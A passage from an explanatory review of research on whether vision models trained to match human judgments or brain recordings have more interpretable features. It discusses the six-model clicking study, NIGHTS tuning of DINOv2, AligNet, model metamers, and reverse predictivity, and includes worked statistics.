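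The result for fine-grained similarity is less informative than it looks, because the six models hardly differ on it, with NIGHTS scores between 83.5% and 87.8%. A comparison that included models with much lower scores might show a benefit.

Locality predicted readability best. People have something definite to look at in a compact feature, such as a wheel or a patch of fur, but have to guess what the active regions of a spread-out feature have in common. The scoring may explain part of the link between locality and plausibility, because CLIP judged each description against small crops around the most active spots, which show more of a compact feature than of a spread-out one. But the scores barely changed when Colin and colleagues used whole pictures, and locality is also linked to agreement, which compares only people's words. The click scores don't obviously explain the link with localizability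 either, since they are slightly stricter for compact features.

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar effect within models in 2023 and found none. Units with more local activity were no easier to read, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. The 2023 study tested single units with the older task, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. But if locality itself made features readable, we would expect some sign of it within a model too. The apparent effect of locality may partly come from something else that differs between the six models, such as their training.

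DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored nearly nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. It agrees with people on THINGS only slightly more often, though (43.3% against 41.9%). CLIP agrees with people much more often, at 50.7%, yet its features were no easier to locate than DINOv3's. So a model's features can be this easy to locate even if the model doesn't organise objects especially like a person. DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that encouraging local features caused the improvement.

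### How much six models can show

The correlation of 0.84 between THINGS scores and localizability is the best evidence so far that human-like models are easier to read. The figures behind it appear in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the same experiment. The one exception is DINOv3's localizability, which is 80 in the abstract but 79.6 in the full paper. Using 79.6, the average localizability is 78.0, and the average THINGS score is 45.8. The last column multiplies each model's two distances from those averages.

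| Model | Localizability | THINGS | Distances from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 47.5 | 2.3 and 1.7 | 3.91 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 50.6 | 8.0 and 4.8 | 38.40 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 41.9 | −7.0 and −3.9 | 27.30 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 43.3 | 1.6 and −2.5 | −4.00 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 50.7 | 1.7 and 4.9 | 8.33 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 40.8 | −6.6 and −5.0 | 33.00 |

The products add up to 106.94. The squared distances add up to 167.30 for localizability and 96.40 for THINGS, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

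$$r = \frac{106.94}{\sqrt{167.30 \times 96.40}} = 0.84$$

If the two properties were unrelated, six models would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04), which just meets the usual 5% standard. More than half of the correlation comes from DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are low on both measures. Among the other four, the correlation is about 0.5, which means very little with so few models.

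A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so extreme values matter less. From the hardest to locate to the easiest, the order is DINOv2, SigLIP, DINOv3, CLIP, ViT-S, ViT-B. From the lowest THINGS score to the highest, it is SigLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3, ViT-S, ViT-B, CLIP. CLIP differs by two places, DINOv3 by none and each of the others by one. The squared differences add up to 8, which gives

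$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} = 0.77$$

With six models, chance produces a rank correlation this strong in either direction about 10% of the time (p ≈ 0.10), so this version misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The full paper labels its 0.84 as a rank correlation, but that must be a mistake, because six models without ties can give 0.83 or 0.89 but nothing in between.

The result is also sensitive to small changes. Using the abstract's figure of 80 for DINOv3 instead of 79.6 moves it ahead of CLIP and lowers the rank correlation to 0.60 (p ≈ 0.24). A difference of 0.4 points is far too small to show which model's features are easier to identify.

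The number of comparisons weakens the evidence further. Colin and colleagues tested 11 properties against three measures of readability, which makes 33 correlations. We would expect one or two to fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and seven did. But the three measures largely agree, so a chance result on one would probably appear on the others, and the matching values for THINGS are closer to one finding than to three. A strict correction for 33 tests requires p below about 0.0015, and only the correlation between locality and plausibility passes. Counting just the 11 properties as separate tests raises the limit to about 0.0045, which the THINGS correlations still don't meet.

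The relationship could still be real. The data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98, and the results for Levels are in the same direction but not significant. But Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models are too few to separate properties that tend to occur together, such as locality and coarse-grained similarity. Supervised training could have given ViT-B both of these properties as well as its readable features. A more direct test is to change one model's similarity to people and measure its features again, as a later experiment with DINOv2 did.

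### The missing comparison with brains

Neither the 2023 comparison nor the six-model study compared readability with recordings from the visual cortex. Colin and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously studied the link between feature interpretability and human alignment of any kind. No published study appears to test whether people find features easier to identify in models that better match cortical recordings.

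The closest work covers only parts of the question. Klindt and colleagues compared how interpretable a network and the visual cortex are, but did not test whether the more brain-like of two models is more interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) relates vision models' SAE features to fMRI recordings. This can help show which features have a counterpart in the brain, but a feature with a counterpart could still be hard for people to identify.

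The behavioural results are a poor substitute for this test. Behavioural and neural scores often rise together, but the six-model study suggests that the kind of similarity matters, since agreement with people's coarse-grained judgments tracked readability and agreement with their fine-grained judgments did not. There is some reason to expect a brain score to track readability, because the comparison of monkeys and people showed that IT cortex separates animals from objects. But IT also carries information about backgrounds and fine visual detail, and a model could score well by matching those instead.

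Researchers could run the missing test without making new brain recordings. The six models are available, the localizability scores exist, and Brain-Score provides public recordings from V4 and IT. But six models would again be too few, because a study would need about 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95 and used about 40 people per model for the clicking task, so paying participants for 29 models would cost roughly $3,400. The models' brain scores would also need to vary independently of their locality, training data and size, and finding 29 such models would probably be harder than paying the participants.

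## Does training a vision model on human or brain data make its features easier to read?

Only one published experiment has tested with human participants whether further training on human data makes a vision model's features easier to read. DINOv2's features became much easier to read and the model lost some accuracy, but the experiment didn't establish that the human data caused the improvement. For brain data, the only evidence is a four-week course project. Other researchers have trained vision models on human or brain data, but they measured accuracy, robustness or similarity and only hoped that readability would improve.

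### DINOv2 before and after

In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a copy that the creators of NIGHTS had trained further on that dataset. This training adjusts the network so that its distances match people's answers on the NIGHTS triplets. Colin and colleagues expected it to make the network less sensitive to details people hardly notice, such as fine texture and small distortions, and so make its features easier to understand. They also tested DINOv3, whose training encourages local features but did not include NIGHTS.

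Participants did the clicking task on SAE features, with 1,677 trials per model, as in the six-model comparison. Colin and colleagues recruited 162 people and analysed the answers of the 119 who passed the quality checks.

| Model | Agreement with people on NIGHTS (%) | Median click score (%) | Accuracy at naming objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 84.0 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 78.1 | 83.9 |
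| DINOv2 trained on NIGHTS | 95.5 | 86.8 | 77.0 |

Chance is 50, so the extra training raised people's scores from 21 points above chance to 37. The tuned copy's features were significantly easier to locate than those of DINOv2 or DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other. Weak evidence also suggests that the differences were largest for the features that mattered most to the model's prediction, which an auditor would probably check first.

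The statistics allow for differences between photographs and participants, but there was only one tuned network and one SAE for each model. Another round of tuning might give a different score. The choice of SAE probably matters less. In the six-model comparison, Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for every model, and keeping only the features that appeared in both SAEs changed a model's score by at most 3.3 points, compared with the 15.6-point gain from tuning.

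The tuning also raised DINOv2's error rate substantially, from 16% of pictures to 23%. Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues had already found that training on human similarity judgments can harm classification, although it helped with estimating depth, counting objects and retrieving pictures of a particular object. Whether the tuning is worthwhile therefore depends on what the model is for.

For naming objects, the tuning looks like a poor tradeoff. The tuned DINOv2 had roughly the same click score and accuracy as ViT-B, the ordinary classifier in the six-model comparison, which scored 86.0 and 78.9%. ViT-B had no training on similarity judgments and agreed with people on only 83.9% of NIGHTS triplets, so a model can evidently have readable features without an unusually high NIGHTS score. The two experiments chose features slightly differently, but DINOv2 scored almost the same in both.

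### Human judgments or compact features?

Colin and colleagues noticed differences in the tuned copy's features. Their heat maps covered smaller areas, they seemed to depend less on the surroundings, and the synthetic images that activated them most contained less visual detail. The tuned features even looked more local than DINOv3's. Colin and colleagues judged this by eye and didn't calculate the locality score they used in the later study.

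They suspect that the change also explains the fall in accuracy. Surroundings help a network name an object (a boat usually has water around it), so a network whose features ignore them has less information to use. The features may have become easier to read partly because there was less in them to understand. An auditor would gain little if the tuning had only removed the complicated features, although a model that really didn't use them would have fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed.

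Some of the gain could also come from participants always clicking on the main object, a shortcut that would work better if tuning moved features from the background to that object. Colin and colleagues didn't ask participants to describe the tuned features in words, which would have been a useful check.

To test whether the human judgments mattered, researchers could train another copy of DINOv2 on the same NIGHTS pictures, using answers from a simple rule that often disagrees with people, such as choosing the picture with the closer average colour. If the features became just as easy to locate, the benefit would come from this style of training and not from the human judgments. Random answers would be a weak control because they contain no rule for the network to learn. Answers from another network, such as DINOv3, would also be a weak control because they would mostly repeat the human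 judgments. DINOv3 agrees with people on 88% of the triplets.

Separating the effect of the human judgments from the effect of compactness would require training two more copies of the model. One would learn compact features without human judgments, and the other would learn from the judgments with a penalty that kept its features as spread out as before. An easier first step, which needs no new participants, would be to calculate the locality of every feature in the existing trials and compare the original and tuned models on equally compact features. If the tuned model's advantage disappeared, compactness would be the likely explanation.

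### Why didn't NIGHTS scores predict readability?

Training on NIGHTS made one model's features easier to locate, but NIGHTS scores did not predict click scores across the six models. This may be because the NIGHTS scores that Colin and colleagues list for those models span a narrow range, all well below the tuned DINOv2's score. With only six models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.92 to 0.60, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

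But the range can't be the whole explanation. Tuning raised DINOv2's score by 8.7 points on NIGHTS and 15.6 on the clicking task, a gain of about 1.8 points on the task for each point on NIGHTS. If that rate applied to every model, ViT-B, which is 2.9 points below DINOv2 on NIGHTS, should be about 5 points below it on the clicking task. Instead it scored 15 points higher. The three models in the tuning experiment don't follow a single rate either. DINOv3 is only 1 point above DINOv2 on NIGHTS but 6.9 points above it on the clicking task. The tuned copy of DINOv2 is 7.7 points above DINOv3 on NIGHTS but only 8.7 above it on the clicking task.

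Tuning on fine distinctions may also have improved the model's agreement with people on broad ones, which did go with readable features, but probably not by enough to explain the 15.6-point gain on the clicking task. In the six-model data, each extra point on THINGS goes with about 1.1 points on the clicking task. At that rate, DINOv2's THINGS score would have to rise by 14 points, from 41.9% to about 56%, and CLIP, the best of the six, reached only 50.7%. Tuning on NIGHTS seems unlikely to produce such a large rise because the three pictures in a triplet usually show the same kind of thing and so carry little information about whether a dog belongs with a cat or a bus. Colin and colleagues don't give a THINGS score for the tuned copy, so this is a guess, but it would be quick to check.

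Compactness explains both results most easily. Locality was the best predictor of click scores across the six models, and the tuned features look more local than the originals. A model can agree with people about which pictures are alike while using features that spread across the whole picture, so a high NIGHTS score doesn't guarantee compact features. On this account, the tuning helped because it made the features more compact, not because it raised the NIGHTS score. This doesn't yet explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no such effect within a model.

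### Training on brain recordings

*Towards Behavioral-Alignment via Representation Alignment* (Pogoncheff, 2024) tested whether training a vision model on brain data makes its features easier to read. The project was a runner-up for an interpretability prize on an AI alignment course, according to its published summary, *Can Neural Encoding Strategies in Humans be Useful for AI Alignment?* (2024). Pogoncheff trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, then trained a copy to predict fMRI responses in V4 from people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. To limit forgetting, the training also encouraged the copy to give the same answers as the original.

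Pogoncheff measured readability with Klindt and colleagues' automated index, which compares the pictures that most activate a unit. In this version, a lower score means the pictures are more alike.

| | Original network | Trained on V4 data |
|---|---|---|
| Average index (lower is better) | 0.354 | 0.322 |
| Spread across units (standard deviation) | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 93.25 | 87.43 |

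The improvement is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random unit from the tuned network scores better than a random unit from the original about 69% of the time, but the tuned network makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Pogoncheff calls the result preliminary and suggests that more data and more careful training might reduce the loss of accuracy.

The statistical test treats the units as the sample, so it shows that these two networks differ, but not that V4 data would improve another network. Pogoncheff also matched the network's last layer to V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, although the original hypothesis was about later areas. The index can also improve without the units becoming easier to understand. For example, if training made a unit less selective for content and more selective for blue backgrounds, its top pictures might look more alike.

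The most serious gap is the lack of a control network trained on the same photographs with shuffled brain data, in which each picture is paired with the response to a different one. The tuned network had a second round of training and saw photographs of whole scenes that the original never saw, and either difference could have changed its units. The control would share both differences but have no useful information about how V4 responds to each picture.

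Studies of robustness show how much such a control can matter. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, trained a small network to name objects while matching recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT. They used three different methods to measure the match, then tested the network on 19 kinds of image corruption, such as fog and low contrast. The results depended heavily on the method:

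| Matching method | Corruptions handled better than without brain data | Effect of shuffling the brain data |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 4 | Significantly different results on 9 |
| InfoNCE | At most 2 | None |
| DCCA | 0 | Much worse on all 19 |

With InfoNCE, shuffled data also improved the network, so a researcher who compared the tuned network only with the original might wrongly credit the brain data. With DCCA, a researcher who compared real recordings only with shuffled ones could make the same error, because the shuffled recordings damaged the network while the real ones left it no better than the original. A readability experiment therefore needs both an untuned network and a shuffled control. Jain and colleagues also point out that, in earlier work, noise with similar statistics produced gains about as large as those from V1 data.

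Recordings from later visual areas seem to make a network harder to fool in a way that noise doesn't. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested networks guided by fMRI from seven areas along the human ventral pathway. They used adversarial attacks, tiny changes to a picture that people barely notice but that make a network misname it. Guidance from later areas made the networks more resistant than guidance from V1 did, and networks guided by random or shuffled data did not show the same gains.

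Shao and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that the more a network relied on a band of medium-sized detail that people need to recognise objects, the better it resisted attack, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But when they trained networks directly to rely on that band, resistance got worse. The reliance was probably a by-product of learning brain-like representations. Compact features could likewise be a by-product of whatever makes features readable. If so, training a model to have them might not make it easier to understand.

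In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained the later stages of CORnet-S to match recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). Jain and colleagues report that the network then matched IT better, even for animals and images it had not trained on, and that it also behaved more like people and resisted adversarial attacks better. These results make it more likely that the network learned something general about IT, but they don't measure whether people can read its features.

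Larger experiments are now practical. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that training a ViT-S on more recordings steadily raised its match with the brain, with no clear sign of levelling off, on every dataset except one set of noisy scalp recordings. Researchers could give the clicking task to copies of the model trained on increasing amounts of brain data, and to copies trained on equal amounts of shuffled data. If readability rose only with the real recordings, that would be much better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

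### AligNet and the neural harmonizer

NIGHTS focuses on fine distinctions, while AligNet, a method that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, focuses on broad ones. Broad distinctions were associated with readable features in the six-model comparison, so AligNet may be the most promising method that nobody appears to have tested for readability.

People have judged only a small fraction of the triplets needed to retrain a large model, so AligNet uses another model's answers in place of human ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted the representations of a large SigLIP model to fit people's choices on THINGS. This "teacher" reached 61.7% agreement with those choices, close to the human limit of 66.7%. They used the teacher to sort a large photograph collection into clusters, then drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher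 could label as many of these triplets as they needed.

A second model, the student, then learned to imitate the teacher. For each triplet, both models give a probability that each of the three possible pairs is the most similar. Training reduces

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} t_k \log \frac{t_k}{s_k} + \lambda \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert^2$$

where $t_k$ and $s_k$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for pair $k$, $\theta^*$ is the student's original weights and $\theta$ its current ones. Suppose the pictures show a dog, a cat and a bus. The teacher gives the dog and cat a probability of 0.90 and each of the other pairs 0.05, while the student gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The first term is then 0.55, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree. The second term discourages large changes to the weights, which helps to preserve the finer distinctions that the student already makes.

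The training reorganised the models as intended. An ordinary ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours and textures, but after the training it placed them closer to other animals. On the coarse-grained part of Levels, DINOv2's agreement with people rose from 57.4% to 68.6%. For comparison, one person's answers match the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. The models also became less certain on the triplets that people took longer to answer.

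Unlike the tuning on NIGHTS, retraining with AligNet didn't obviously reduce performance. Given one labelled example of each category, the retrained models classified pictures better in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong. If AligNet's features are also easier to read, then it is possible to make a model more readable without losing accuracy.

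The case for expecting this is weaker than it looks because the two research groups got conflicting measurements of broad similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues' original ViT-B scored only 36.1% on coarse-grained Levels triplets, barely better than guessing, while DINOv2 scored far higher. In the six-model comparison, ViT-B was well ahead of DINOv2 on THINGS, and coarse-grained Levels scores tended to rise with readability. The groups may have used different versions of ViT-B or calculated distance differently. Until someone explains the conflict, it is hard to be sure which property of a model the THINGS correlation reflects.

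The publicity leaves out this uncertainty. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the researchers, calls the work an important step toward "more interpretable, cognitively grounded AI". There is a precedent for this hope. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues built a set of dimensions from people's odd-one-out choices and asked 20 people to name each one. In another test, 20 people placed new pictures along the dimensions, and their answers agreed well with the model. But those dimensions came from human choices, not from inside an image network. Colin and colleagues observe that later research has mostly treated better prediction of human judgments as a substitute for testing interpretability.

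A proper test would be cheap. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their retrained models, and they have an unaligned comparison model called UnaligNet. At the six-model comparison's rates, paying participants would cost about $240 to test one model before and after AligNet, plus $120 to test a control that learned from a teacher that wasn't adjusted to match human choices.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) describes the neural harmonizer, a method that trains networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important. The human data came from ClickMe, a game in which a person reveals a picture bit by bit while a network tries to name the object. The game produced importance maps for nearly 200,000 pictures. Fel and colleagues made a network's own map by calculating how much a small change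 to each pixel would affect the network's answer. Training then penalised the network for wrong answers and for differences between the two maps, which it compared at several levels of detail.

Harmonizing a vision transformer raised its match with people's maps from 28.7% to 72.6% of the level of agreement between people, and raised its accuracy by 4%. The network also relied much less on the background. In a separate experiment, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. As more of the picture became visible, the harmonized transformer improved at a more human-like rate than the ordinary one, although nobody had trained it to do so.

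Fel and colleagues write that more human-like models would resolve problems with interpretability, but they didn't test whether people could understand the features. An importance map shows only which parts of a picture affect the answer, and in the six-model comparison, attending to the same regions as people was almost unrelated to readability. Still, the harmonized network depends less on surroundings, and the tuned DINOv2 seems to as well. If compactness is what helps, the harmonizer might also improve readability, without the loss of accuracy.

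### Models with a cortex-like layout

Neurons that respond to similar things often lie close together in the visual cortex. IT, for example, has patches that respond mainly to faces. The units in an ordinary network have no such arrangement, and a face unit's neighbours in the list can respond to anything. Topographic models give each unit a position on an artificial sheet of cortex and encourage nearby units to respond alike. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes a training objective of the form

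$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{spatial}}$$

where the first term is the network's usual error and the second is larger when neighbours respond differently. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the layout matters. With the layout in place, the researchers could slide a simulated electrode array across the sheet until its responses matched those of a real array in a monkey's IT cortex.

According to *TopoLM* (2024), early versions arranged only the later layers, but newer ones arrange every layer and reproduce some of the maps in V1 as well as the category patches in IT. *TopoNets* (2025) reports patches for faces, bodies and scenes. Pictures of these patches look much easier to understand than an unordered list of units, which probably explains part of their appeal.

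Units can be neatly arranged without being any easier to read. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) compared two versions of a model trained on the same data. Selective units formed large clusters in the version with the spatial term and were scattered in the version without it. But moving a face unit next to other face units doesn't change what it responds to. The spatial term might make some units harder to read, since a unit between a face patch and a body patch has to resemble both sets of neighbours.

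A layout could still show an auditor where to find more units like one that already looks suspicious. It would help less with a rare feature that has no patch of its own. No experiment seems to have tested either possibility with people. *Topoformer* (2025) expressed the hope that a cortex-like layout would make language models more interpretable, but reported that the main dimensions of the layout "were not easily interpreted", and that the same was true of the human language network.

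## What in a brain-like model has no counterpart in people?

A high brain score shows that a model contains some of what researchers record in the brain. An auditor also needs to know what else the model contains, because there is less reason to expect people to understand those parts. Researchers have looked for them in two ways. One group built images that a model treats like a photograph of a dog or a boat, and asked people what they saw. Another used brain recordings to predict the model's units, the reverse of the usual method.

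### Images that match a photograph only inside the model

Two physically different inputs are metamers if a system responds to both in the same way. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) recounts how pairs like this helped to show that human colour vision relies on three types of sensor.

A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a model as a natural input does. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them for models of vision and hearing. They recorded the activity $a$ that a photograph produces at one stage, then fed the model an image of random noise, which produces activity $a'$. They adjusted the noise, pixel by pixel and over many steps,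 to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert a' - a \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

while the model's weights stayed fixed.

Suppose a stage only adds up two pixels. The photograph's pixels are 3 and 1, so the stage's activity is 4. The noise starts with pixels of 0.5 and 1.5, so the activity is 2. Both pixels affect the sum equally, so the procedure raises both by the same amount, to 1.5 and 2.5. The activity is now 4 for both images, although their pixels still differ. Later stages receive only this sum, so their activity is also the same for both images.

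Ignoring some differences is useful, since a dog is the same dog in sunlight and in shade. The metamer test checks whether a model ignores the same differences as people. If it does, people should be able to name a metamer as easily as the original photograph.

Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the model gave it the same label as the original photograph and its activity in the model matched the photograph's far better than a random image's would. Participants then assigned photographs and metamers to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The first five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a neural prediction benchmark at the time. Participants could name metamers from the early stages, which look much like the original photographs. They did worse at later stages and were near chance at the last ones, where many of the metamers look like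 noise. Their wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

Five networks with larger training sets gave the same result, as did networks trained without labels and networks trained in ways that favored shape over texture. In two speech-recognition networks, late-stage metamers of spoken words sounded like noise.

This limits what an auditor can conclude from a readable feature. An SAE computes its features from activity at one stage, so a close metamer of a rabbit photograph would activate nearly the same features as the photograph. If DINOv2 behaves like the networks in the experiment, its features for ears, face and paws could all be active for an image in which people see only noise. The label "rabbit's ear" would be right for photographs but leave out everything else that activates the feature. This may not matter in ordinary use, because such images rarely arise by chance, but an attacker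 could make one.

When a model fails the test, Feather and colleagues conclude only that its representations are not enough to explain how people recognise things. Those representations may still be present in the brain. Passing wouldn't prove much either, because a model that copied its input unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers and explain nothing about vision.

### Brain scores don't replace the metamer test

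Feather and colleagues also compared 26 vision models' brain scores with how recognisable their metamers were. For V1, V2, V4 and IT, they took the model stage that best predicted the area and measured how often people could name metamers from that stage. The two measures correlated modestly for V4 and IT, but no correlation was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Given the noise in the data, the correlation for IT could have been as high as 0.92.

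Brain scores and metamer recognisability could still be related. With 26 models and a correction for four brain areas, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The models also had similar brain scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Among 17 hearing models, the correlation was −0.06 for the auditory cortex as a whole but 0.58 for a region that responds to speech (p = 0.08 after correction). RSA gave similar results for these hearing models. It is clearer that a good brain score doesn't guarantee recognisable metamers, since people could hardly ever name the late-stage metamers of several top-ranked networks.

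Adversarial training helped more. Researchers alter the pictures to fool the network as it learns, and train it to give the right label anyway. Every variant that Feather and colleagues tried on vision models made the metamers easier for people to recognise, while random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Metamers from late stages of the models were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the multiple-choice task probably made them seem more recognisable than they were, because people can often guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

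The benefit doesn't seem to come from robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the ones that were harder to fool did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One blurs its activity slightly before reducing the resolution, and the other starts with a fixed block of filters that imitates V1. The blurred version had much more recognisable metamers, so imitating part of the visual cortex was less effective here than a standard signal-processing step.

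### Quirks of individual models

Much of what an artificial network ignores is peculiar to that network rather than shared by all of them. Feather and colleagues, who call these peculiarities idiosyncratic invariances, tested for them by giving each model's metamers to the other models. The others mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet50. Across 219 stages of vision models, the metamers that other networks recognised also tended to be the ones that people recognised. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances, because it made metamers more recognisable to other networks as well as to people.

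Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) later tried to cancel the quirks out in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting each noise image to match several networks in turn. Late-stage metamers from a single network were unrecognisable, whether it was convolutional or a vision transformer. Metamers made with four convolutional networks were recognisable and looked fairly natural. Those made with four ordinary transformers were neither recognisable nor natural-looking, which is discouraging because DINOv2 and many other current vision models are transformers. However, Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks and image-quality scores, so people might rank the metamers differently.

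Human brains may have quirks too. This method can't generate metamers for a person because it needs access to all of the system's activity and connections. Thobani and colleagues suggest that different subjects may have different metamers, which would limit how well one brain can predict another. Feather and colleagues reply that a system can recognise things without having quirks, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. This is a reasonable argument about networks, but it doesn't show how many quirks a brain has.

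Kamao and colleagues approached human metamers more directly. They altered a photograph along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet50, adjusting the size of the change according to whether the participant could spot it. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to those based on its late ones. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network matches people worse at the early stages, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch at the late stages. However, Kamao's participants had to spot any difference between two pictures, while Feather's had to name an object. Kamao and colleagues also altered only texture-like statistics of the network's activity. Even with these differences, an auditor shouldn't assume that either end of a network is the human-like one.

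Metamers show that a stage contains a mismatch, but not which units are responsible. To determine which parts of the model an auditor can trust, researchers need a score for each unit.

### Predicting the model from the brain

Neural predictivity is also called forward predictivity, because it uses the model to predict brain recordings. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) measured how well the recordings predict each unit in the model.

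Consider a model with three units. A responds to dogs, B to cars and C to the graininess of the picture, and all three vary independently. The brain has two recording sites, which respond as

$$s_1 = 3A + B, \qquad s_2 = A - B$$

The model predicts both sites perfectly by giving C a weight of zero, so its forward score is 100%. In the other direction,

$$A = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{4}, \qquad B = \frac{s_1 - 3s_2}{4}$$

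but no combination of the two sites predicts C. The average reverse score is 67%, and the unit-by-unit scores identify C as the one without a counterpart.

Muzellec and Kar applied this to recordings from macaque IT cortex. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the monkeys saw 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, and 300 drawings, outlines or other artistic variations of the same objects. Models that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that the IT recordings could not predict. Recordings from two monkeys predicted each other equally well.

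An auditor who picks the model with the highest forward score could end up with more foreign units to inspect. The talk summary *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* reports that larger models, and models that performed better on a single task, tended to have higher forward predictivity but lower reverse predictivity. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both.

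### Has the brain's counterpart gone unrecorded?

*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) describes recordings from only 288 sites in two macaques, so a model unit may seem to have no counterpart in IT just because that counterpart was not recorded.

The three-unit example shows how this could happen. Suppose researchers had recorded only $s_1$. If A and B vary by the same amount, $s_1$ explains 90% of the variance in A but only 10% in B. The car unit would then appear to match the brain almost as poorly as the graininess unit, even though the brain represents cars.

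If the recordings were simply too sparse to predict these model units, one monkey's recorded sites should also fail to predict many of the other's. Kohitij Kar, the study's senior author, told York University that this failure does not occur between brains. The recorded sites therefore contain enough information to predict typical IT responses, and the unpredictable units are unlikely to be mostly ordinary IT features that the electrodes missed.

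Symmetry between the monkeys wouldn't have been enough to answer the question, because with one site in each monkey, the variance explained is the same in both directions by definition, even if it is only 5%. The answer also depends on one monkey's sites predicting the other's well. It is stronger if the asymmetry with models remains when researchers sample only as many model units as they have recording sites. Feather and colleagues' NeuroAI Turing Test has a similar requirement.

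Some unpredictable units could still have a counterpart, such as a rare kind of IT neuron that the electrodes missed in both animals, or a neuron in another area, such as V4. The relationship might also be too curved for a linear formula, as Thobani and colleagues found between copies of the same network. Muzellec and Kar call the unpredictable dimensions "biologically inaccessible", but the evidence only shows that a linear combination of these IT sites doesn't predict them on these images.

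Brain scans lead to a similar conclusion. Chen and Bonner used fMRI recordings of all the visually responsive cortex in eight people and found that most of their networks' dimensions were neither shared with the brain nor common to other networks. This was true even of 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The placement of a few electrodes can't explain this result, but fMRI is too blurred to pick up every feature, and Chen and Bonner counted all dimensions, including many that hardly vary from one image to another.

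The size of the mismatch may also depend on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 models with recordings from two macaques as they either passively viewed images or identified the objects in them. The models matched the recordings less closely during the identification task. Benchmarks usually rely on passive viewing, so they may overstate how closely models match the brain during a task.

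### Common and unique units

Muzellec and Kar call a model's units "common" if IT predicts them well and "unique" if it predicts them poorly. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, they compared the best-predicted tenth of each model's units with the worst-predicted tenth. Eighty people took object discrimination tests, and the monkeys did 45 tasks, one for each pair among the ten kinds of object. In a vision transformer and three convolutional networks, the best-predicted units were better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how well people and monkeys could tell the objects apart.

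Common units predict the behaviour of people and monkeys, but an auditor wants to know what the model will do. A unit can be unrelated to human mistakes and still decide the model's answer. If the ruler feature in the skin-cancer program turned out to be unique, an auditor who read only the common units would learn where the program resembles a doctor but miss the reason it fails.

Other unique units may be harmless leftovers from the random starting weights that training never put to use. Kar thinks models solve visual tasks partly with strategies the brain may not use. Switching off the unique units would directly test whether the model uses them, because its answers should change if it does.

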